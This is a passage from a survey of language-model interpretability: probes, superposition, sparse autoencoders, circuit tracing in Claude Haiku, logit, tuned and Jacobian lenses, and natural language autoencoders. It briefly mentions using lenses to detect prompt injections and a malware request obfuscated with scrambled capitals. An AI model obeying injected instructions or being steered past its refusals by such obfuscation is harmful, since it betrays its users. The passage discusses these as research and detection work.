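where p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the strength. The earlier method had needed several rounds of optimisation. Since the simple change also altered the predicted moves, the evidence for this representation is unusually complete. But it covers a single game, and *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the board state applies only to the domain on which the model was trained and doesn't explain why such a representation emerges.

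### Place and time in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news stories from the hidden states at their names. Linear representations thus also appear in ordinary language models far larger than Othello-GPT.

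Finding a board state in Othello-GPT differs from finding a city's latitude in a language model. Othello-GPT has to update its board after every move, but the latitude of Paris doesn't change. A model that can recall the city's country, language and climate may contain enough information for a probe to estimate the latitude, even if the model has no internal map. Coordinates are also of little use for predicting most text, while every prediction in Othello depends on the board.

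Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, point out that the earlier probing work left open whether models use their spatial representations. They found such representations in an encoder, DeBERTa, and a decoder, GPT-Neo. Altering them affected both next-word prediction and performance on a task that relied on geography. This supports a causal role in those two models but doesn't establish one in Llama 2 70B.

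*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the Othello experiments because it concerns the positions of objects relative to one another. The researchers found directions for six spatial relations and added each to the hidden state at the last token in 100 cases. The model's answer changed as intended in every case for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". The high scores show that the directions can control the answer, but a vector added at the last token could do this by making the word "above" more likely, without moving anything in an internal layout. In Othello-GPT, changing one square altered which other squares were legal moves. There is still little evidence of such indirect effects in large language models.

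## Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so few are as easy to label as the Barack Obama neuron in Qwen2.5 7B. Researchers have therefore looked for a better unit of description. The leading candidate is the feature, a direction in the hidden states that represents one property. The theory of features comes from toy networks with a handful of dimensions, but researchers now look for features in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

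### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a property as a direction φ in its hidden states. The dot product φ·h then measures how strongly the property is present, and adding φ to h strengthens it. On the strong version of the hypothesis, a hidden state is roughly a sum of such directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each α is the strength of one feature. On the weak version, only some properties work this way. Successful linear probes and steering directions, such as the one for grammatical number in Gemma 2B, support the weak version but don't establish the strong one. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

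If features had to be at right angles to one another, a hidden state with 4,096 entries could hold only 4,096 of them. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent many more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is interference, in which one active feature also changes the readings for others.

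Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to find out when this cost is worth paying. Each entry of the input x stands for one feature. It is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of I × (x − x′)² over all the features, where I is a feature's importance. Each column of W is the direction for one feature.

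Suppose there are three equally important features and h has two dimensions. The network could use one dimension for each of two features and ignore the third, or it could space the three feature directions 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then h = (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and each active feature is reconstructed as 0.5. If all three are active with a value of 1, they cancel out and h is zero.

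The better choice therefore depends on how often features are active together. As a simple example, suppose every active feature equals 1 and b is zero. If each feature is active 5% of the time, ignoring one of them gives an average squared error of 0.05, while the triangle gives about 0.004. If each is active half the time, superposition is worse, because the triangle's error rises to 0.56 while ignoring one feature gives 0.50.

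The trained networks behaved similarly. When a network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance, and the inputs were never zero, it represented only the two most important features. When inputs were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions, because they had no way to remove the interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study, uses the same equations for the case where all features matter equally. It also distinguishes partial superposition, in which some features are still missing, from full representation.

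In all of this work, the researchers decided what the features were. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results would generalise to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes were partly specific to the toy model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats its diagram of when superposition occurs as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer.

In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Gemma 2B shows a similar pattern, with singular and plural subjects at opposite ends of one direction, but a single feature with two values would produce the same pattern.

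### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy network, researchers know W and can check which features it stores. In a language model they have only the hidden states, so they have to estimate the directions and the strengths together. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a hidden state h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has one entry per feature, usually many more than h has, and most of them are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the original design, training minimises

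loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours using few features, and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_dec at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose h is 10 times one dictionary direction and λ is 2. The loss is (10 − f)² + 2f, which is lowest at f = 9. Newer designs avoid this. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries of f, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features, whatever their strength.

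The features come without labels. Researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, then describe what those texts have in common or ask a language model to do so. These descriptions can be wrong even in simple cases. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first thought that one of Haiku's features represented sums ending in 5. Testing it on the full range of addition problems showed that it was a lookup feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Researchers have no such complete test for a feature that seems to represent, say, a harmful request.

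### Larger models and dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, many of which were easier to interpret than the neurons. A year later, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. The weights of Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed, so outside researchers could not repeat the work on these models.

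Newer open collections cover every layer of smaller models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for five Gemma 3 models, with separate dictionaries at each layer for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, including two mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Features per dictionary | Layers covered |
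|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | about 4,000 in the main analysis | its only layer |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | up to 34 million | one |
| GPT-4 (2024) | up to 16 million | one |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters (2025) | up to about 256,000, or 1 million in four layers | all |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters (2026) | about 32,000 to 128,000 | all |

In *Qwen-Scope*, suppressing a feature for Chinese stopped a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer, and activating one for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. These examples were selected, but they test how the features affect output. The dictionary training excluded hidden states with extremely large norms, most often those at the first token, because they made training unstable. The resulting dictionaries are therefore poorly suited to studying massive activations, on which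 some models depend.

Autoencoders for the largest open models would be expensive. An autoencoder has about 2 × (width of h) × (number of features) parameters, so one with a million features for a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B would have about 33 billion. It would also need hidden states from hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, propose a cheaper method, which uses saved hidden states as the dictionary. To decompose a new hidden state, it takes these steps:

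1. Find the dictionary entry with the largest dot product with h, ignoring the sign.
2. Subtract the part of h that lies along that entry.
3. Repeat with the remainder, up to a fixed number of entries.

The method adds a new hidden state to the dictionary if the existing entries reconstruct it too poorly. Training requires one million tokens and about 1% of the time an autoencoder needs. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B when the largest model with public autoencoders had 27 billion parameters.

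Their main comparison with autoencoders used much smaller models, namely two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They replaced the hidden states with their reconstructions and calculated

score = (loss with h set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with h set to zero − original loss)

If the three losses are 10, 2.4 and 2, in that order, the score is 7.6/8, or 0.95. ITDA did about as well as autoencoders or slightly worse on Pythia, and substantially worse on Gemma. Since it did worse on the newer of the two model families, its quality on Llama 3.1 405B is hard to predict. The 405B dictionary is good evidence that the method runs at that size, but running at a given size is the weakest of the four kinds of transfer.

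Each ITDA entry comes labeled with the token and text it came from. The label is of limited use for interpreting the entry, because the hidden state at "bank" in some sentence combines many properties and the label doesn't show which one is relevant. The labels are more useful for comparing models. If two dictionaries of 1,000 entries share 500 labels, their similarity is 500 out of 1,500 distinct labels, or 0.33. This measure did better than CKA at matching corresponding layers.

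### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An autoencoder describes a hidden state but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has almost the same equations, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to find circuits in Qwen3 models.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) holds the strengths of the features that read from layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

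ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where the matrix D(k→ℓ) contains the directions in which those features write at layer ℓ. A feature that several layers would otherwise have to repeat then appears only once, which makes the resulting circuits simpler.

To trace how a model responds to a prompt, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model.
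2. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values it used.
3. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
5. They remove the features and connections with little influence on the output.

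The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs. Fixing the attention weights makes each feature's total input the sum of the contributions from other nodes. For example, if a feature for Dallas contributes 3 to a feature for Texas, a feature for "state" contributes 1 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input to the Texas feature is 3.5. The error terms ensure that the replacement model's output on the prompt always equals the original model's, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

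Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

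They also found signs of planning in rhyming poems. Before Haiku began a line that ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan. These examples, like the sum of 36 and 59, are successes selected from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the method gave satisfying insight.

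The best available measure of what a transcoder captures without error terms or fixed attention weights comes from a much smaller 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the top prediction of its replacement model, run this way, matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Errors can also hide a whole mechanism. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the request's tokens were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal.

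Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph includes the information that heads move but not why they attend where they do. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph for Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the matching of the two "Aunts", which is the essential step in an induction head. The graph also doesn't explain how Haiku picks out the correct option on a multiple-choice question. The technique is therefore least informative about the attention mechanisms that earlier circuit research explained best.

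Interventions on the original model can test the rest of the graph. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the original and replacement models. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

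Cross-layer transcoders are also hard to scale, because their size grows with the square of the number of layers. By Barez and colleagues' formula, a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per dimension for Llama 3.1 405B would have about 70 trillion parameters, over 170 times as many as the model. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

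### Objections to dictionaries

Unexplained error is a problem for autoencoders too. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of its compute. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. McDougall and colleagues gave some of their autoencoders extra training to preserve the model's predictions as well as its hidden states. This should make the remaining error less harmful to the output, but it doesn't explain what the error contains.

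The features also depend on the random seed. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states with different seeds often share fewer than half their features. Common, clear features and broad groups of related features tend to recur, while rare features vary more. Researchers can keep only the features that recur across several runs, but this takes more compute. A feature that appears in GPT-2's dictionary but not in Llama's may be missing only because of the seed, so testing whether features transfer between the models requires several dictionaries for each.

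A larger dictionary can also divide a property too finely. A feature for "bank" may split usefully into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but other splits can hide a general property. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

Absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already includes its information. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because the dictionary has a feature for that word. The penalty in the loss encourages this. If "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for using both features and 1.41λ for using a single feature for their sum. One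 remedy is Matryoshka training, which encourages general features in the first part of the dictionary by requiring that part to reconstruct hidden states on its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page reports that this training helps find more useful concepts and fixes flaws in earlier autoencoders. For attribution graphs, researchers usually group related features by hand, which takes time and can lose information.

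Dictionaries have also done poorly against simpler methods at classification and steering, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The classification result is unsurprising, because probes are trained on labels that autoencoders never receive. The best reply is that dictionaries are for discovering properties nobody thought to label, and Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when the property is already known. Still, the results seem to have affected research priorities. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, even as it released a large new collection of them.

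Some researchers question whether dictionaries improve much on the model's own neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does so for MLP units, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on all their measures, even after weak neuron activations were set to zero. Their result comes from one 18-layer model, so anyone using a dictionary on another model should include that model's neurons as a baseline.

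The most basic objection is that some properties may not be single directions. A circle that represents the last digit of a number needs two dimensions, and an autoencoder may describe it with many separate features, one for each stretch of the circle. The reconstruction could be accurate even though the features obscure the circle. Elhage and colleagues expected non-linear representations to be inefficient in general, because a neuron can detect a linear feature in one step. This is reason to expect many linear features, but it doesn't rule out important exceptions.

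### Whether readable features confirm superposition

The millions of features in large dictionaries do not prove that models represent more features than they have dimensions. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so 34 million entries are not a count of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some entries may never activate, and feature splitting can spread one property over many entries. Barez and colleagues also point out that autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders, but in a large model this measurement would be subject to the same uncertainty about which features are real.

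Untrained networks are a useful control because, if interpretable features can come from a network that has learned nothing, interpretability alone is weak evidence about what a trained model has learned. The evidence from these networks is mixed. Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that automated interpretability scores were similar for autoencoders trained on random transformers and on trained ones. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, cite earlier work in which autoencoders did badly on random models.

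Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether features affect behaviour. They used Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 features shared across several training checkpoints of the same model. They estimated how much removing each feature would hurt subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint. In Pythia, features for word endings such as "-ists" mattered after 1 billion tokens of training, whereas a feature for plural nouns that refer to people became important later, by 4 billion. Over the same early period, the model's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90%.

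This experiment and the interventions on Haiku are good evidence that some dictionary features correspond to directions the models use, which supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. They are much weaker evidence for superposition, because a direction can affect the output whether or not it shares dimensions with others. The toy theory also predicts that rare features should share dimensions more than common ones, and that features that share dimensions should interfere when they occur together. To test the second prediction in a large decoder, researchers could choose pairs of features with overlapping directions and check whether the model makes more errors when both are present than when only one is. They would need control pairs that are equally rare but don't overlap, since unusual combinations may be difficult for other reasons.

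## Reading very large models: access, cost and lenses

Most of the methods described so far would work on Llama 3.1 405B in principle, because its hidden states have the same form as those of GPT-2 small. But few researchers can run a model that large, and those who do must store and interpret an enormous number of hidden states.

### Storage and memory

At two bytes per entry, saving the hidden states from all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B takes

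126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 4.1 megabytes per token

or 4.1 terabytes for a million tokens. The same number of tokens would take 18 gigabytes in GPT-2 small. Saving the attention and MLP outputs as well would triple both figures. A study that reads only the last token of 2,000 sentences needs about 8 gigabytes, so the choice of reading position affects the cost as well as the result.

Tools that transform hidden states grow even faster, because the number of entries in a matrix that maps one hidden state to another is the square of the width. In Llama 3.1 405B, each matrix has 268 million entries. One matrix per layer comes to about 34 billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as BERT Large has.

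Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, collected hidden states from Llama 3.1 70B running on four 48-gigabyte graphics cards. Their system saves each new token's hidden states as the model generates it, and converts them into vocabulary scores only at the end. A hidden state in this model has 8,192 entries and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the states take about a sixteenth of the space that the scores would. For 1,500 tokens, the residual stream at all 80 layers takes 1.97 gigabytes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the system processed 100 tokens in 4 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for the researchers' version of an older tool, which ran the model again for every layer.

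### Shared models and serving software

Researchers who don't have enough graphics cards can experiment on a model that someone else runs. With NNsight and NDIF, the library and shared service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, an experiment goes through four steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code, for example to set three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10.
2. NNsight records these operations without running them, including where they read from the model and where they change it.
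3. It sends the record to a server that already has the model in memory.
4. The server runs the model and the experiment together, and returns only the values the researcher asked for.

The example in the first step comes from a demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B. Given the text "The truth is the", the altered model produced the opposite of its usual answer, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

Returning only the requested values saves a lot of time. At 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in one of the researchers' tests, 4.1 terabytes would take 19 hours to download. A patching experiment may need only the logit difference, a single number per prompt. Many users can also share one copy of the model on the server, because each experiment changes only its own run. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, communication added a roughly constant delay, and working remotely saved time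 for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025, *eDIF*) set up a European version of the service and tested it with 16 researchers for about six weeks. It had eight 48-gigabyte GPUs, five of which were taken up by a 70-billion-parameter model. The participants mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the largest one. Some waited up to 30 minutes for hidden states to download, and models sometimes froze. The pilot was too short to show what researchers would do with permanent access, but it suggests that they won't move to larger models just because they have access to them.

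Organisations that already run a model for the public can also study its hidden states as it answers requests. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, normally gives no access to these states, but *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that can save or alter chosen ones. In one application, a probe uses the hidden state at the prompt's last token to estimate the risk of a made-up answer before the model writes its first token. The developers describe the slowdown as small, but advise capturing as few states as possible.

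None of these tools lets outsiders probe, patch or compute gradients in closed models such as Claude or GPT-4. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer a service like NDIF while keeping their weights secret. Without such a service, outsiders have to rely on the developers for evidence about these models' internals, and can test the developers' methods only on open models.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

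A lens turns a hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary words. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples, so researchers can use one lens to look for many different properties. In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed the simplest version, the logit lens. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix U to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

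This shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, because a model doesn't use the same directions for the same information at every depth. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b so that the lens's probabilities Q match the model's final probabilities P. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

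KL divergence = sum of P log(P/Q) over the vocabulary

which is zero if the two match exactly. For example, if the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.8 and "six" 0.2, while the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19.

### Trained lenses at 70 and 405 billion parameters

The matrix A makes the tuned lens expensive. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced the cost with a method called OmniLens, which replaces A with

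A = I + BC

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. C reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers and B expands these to the full width again. For Llama 3.1 405B, B, C and b together have 2.1 million parameters per layer, so lenses for all 126 layers need 266 million parameters instead of 33.8 billion.

Restricting the lens to 64 numbers lowers its accuracy slightly in late layers and more in early ones. In GPT-2 small, the restricted lens gave the same most likely token as an ordinary tuned lens 89% of the time at the last layer, but only 57% at the first. The researchers couldn't train full matrices for the 70-billion-parameter model, so they couldn't make this comparison at that size.

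Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary also takes a lot of memory. OmniLens can limit the calculation to the model's most likely tokens. This saves the most memory, but the lens is no longer trained to give low scores to all the other tokens. Alternatively, OmniLens can calculate the terms for the most likely tokens exactly and estimate the rest from a weighted random sample, which on average gives the same result as the full calculation. The table compares the three methods in GPT-2 small by their divergence from the model's final prediction, so lower is better.

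| Tokens in the training loss | Peak memory | Divergence, first four layers | Divergence, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 16.3 GB | 1.019 | 0.043 |
| 512 likeliest | 4.8 GB | 1.631 | 0.050 |
| 256 likeliest and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 1.062 | 0.067 |

Someone studying early layers should therefore include the sampled tokens, even though the simpler loss does slightly better at the last layer.

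Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, six in each of the 80 layers and one at each end of the network. The lenses have 509 million parameters in total, whereas one full matrix per layer would have needed 5.4 billion. Training took about 1,440 GPU hours.

The researchers tested the lenses by using them to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make the model ignore its task. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On five easy tasks, the new trained lenses averaged 0.997, while the logit lens, which needs no training, averaged 0.999. The trained lenses did better on some harder tasks, such as a set of science questions where they scored 0.80 and the logit lens scored 0.68.

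The researchers trained lenses for Llama 3.1 405B for only eight steps, compared with 250 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The run used 96 GPUs, and the loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2. They acknowledge that this shows training can run at that size but doesn't establish that the lenses are useful.

Pettyjohn and colleagues also used the lenses to find where a model produces toxic language. They looked for components whose lens readouts contained many toxic words, then subtracted a direction associated with toxicity from those components. In Llama 3 8B, MLP outputs showed the fewest toxic words, but changing them reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. MLP inputs showed many toxic words, but changing them made the model's text more toxic. The components where a behaviour is most visible may therefore not be the best ones to change, as the experiments on editing facts also suggested.

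The correlation between the two rankings was −0.43, but this is weak evidence that they generally oppose each other because they cover only six types of component. Changing the inputs to attention blocks worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in Llama 3 8B. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested only attention heads, and removing the heads the lenses flagged did not clearly reduce toxicity more than removing random ones. The five most toxic heads accounted for about 10% of the toxic words in that model, compared with 35% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

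### The Jacobian lens

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can skip the intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider before it can answer "eight". If states that represent a spider usually lead to "eight", the tuned lens may learn to show "eight" instead of "spider" as soon as such a state occurs.

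Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, try to avoid this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, each of which measures how much a small change in one number affects another. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's hidden state at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t. The lens is then

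Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J(ℓ)h))

If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. If raising one entry of h by 0.01 raises an entry of the final state by 0.02 on one prompt and by 0.04 on another, the slopes are 2 and 4, and the corresponding entry of J(ℓ) is their average, 3. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context and leaves the words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

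The method needs no training, but each backward pass gives the slopes for only one entry of the final state, so Llama 3.1 405B would need 16,384 passes per prompt. The method's matrices also take as much storage as those of an ordinary tuned lens.

### Results in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was the lens's top word at several layers, although it was not in the sentence. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

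They also edited hidden states using the directions that the lens assigns to words. They measured how strongly a state pointed along the directions for two words, then swapped the two strengths and left the rest of the state unchanged. Strengths of 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", for example, would become 1 and 5. When Claude had been told to think of a sport and then name it, the swap changed its answer from soccer to rugby. Across many categories, the new word reached the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials.

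The lens's directions account for only a small part of the hidden state. The researchers split each concept's vector into a remainder and a combination of 16 lens directions, which typically made up 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping only the combination put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 5%, though both changes were the same size. This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions that control what Claude can report, although some effect was to be expected because the lens selects directions for their influence on output words.

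Experiments are more informative when the swapped word is not itself the answer, and *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the research, describes several. On the prompt about webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. When Claude had to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, replacing Spanish with French changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model therefore seems to have more than one representation of the language, and the lens seems to find the one the model uses to answer questions. The swaps often failed, however. In a larger test with swaps such as France for China, the model gave the answer that fitted the new word in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

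Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, where information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. The lens doesn't depend on that comparison.

The lens also works better at some depths than at others. In roughly the first third of the network, its output is noisy and mostly unreadable, so it is least helpful in the early layers, where earlier studies found that information about individual words is easiest to read. In the last few layers, its output switches to the next token. After "crook" in "crookedly", for example, the fruit disappears and the lens shows "edly". Other researchers have found a similar late shift towards the next token in open decoders.

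Another limitation is that each direction belongs to a single token. A Jacobian lens for Llama 3.1 would therefore have no direction for a word that spans several tokens, such as "corkscrew". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes an extension that derives a direction from the text of a longer word or phrase. The study swaps hidden states while keeping the candidates fixed, to check that the resulting rankings depend on the hidden state and not just on the candidates.

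### Tests of the Jacobian lens on open models

Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, has published Jacobian lenses for open models. *J-Space* used one on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21, and the spider was the top concept from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, but the Jacobian lens revealed the concept earlier, as the method should.

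Anthropic also invited an outside review, and the reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 prompts. The team also tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, which took about an hour with four prompts and eight GPUs. The results looked reasonable, but the team did not check them closely. The method is therefore feasible for large open models, at least for labs that can run a backward pass through them.

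The reviewer found the evidence for intermediate steps in Claude convincing. If a model works out "France" and then "Paris", swapping the country at the right layers should affect the answer more than swapping the capital, and in Claude it did. In some prompts on the Qwen model, however, the two swaps worked about equally well, so a swap there may work because the two words have similar directions. The reviewer concluded that the lens is useful for suggesting hypotheses about what a model is doing, but less useful for confirming them.

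*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in open models, the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and persist across positions. The lens may therefore miss representations that the model uses briefly and then discards. The standard method also fails for some model designs. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, and got readable results only by measuring effects on a target other than the final state.

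### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes a hidden state in sentences instead of single words. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses a hidden state and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. One network, the verbalizer, receives the hidden state h and writes a description. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. The verbalizer learns by trial and error to maximise

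reward = −(average squared difference between the entries of h and ĥ)

Both networks start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from and adds a learned linear map. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when it started from exact copies. The developers therefore first trained both networks on hidden states paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text.

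A small reconstruction error shows that the description carries information about the hidden state, but the description could still be false. The two networks learn together and could come to use words in ways that would mislead a human reader, so researchers have added other checks.

One question is whether the descriptions contain information that the model can't or won't report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Qwen3 8B, for example with English essays by speakers of nine native languages. Qwen had to identify properties such as the writer's native language from either the text or descriptions of four to eight hidden states from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all 32 wordings of the question, so they must add information that the model doesn't readily use when it answers from the text alone.

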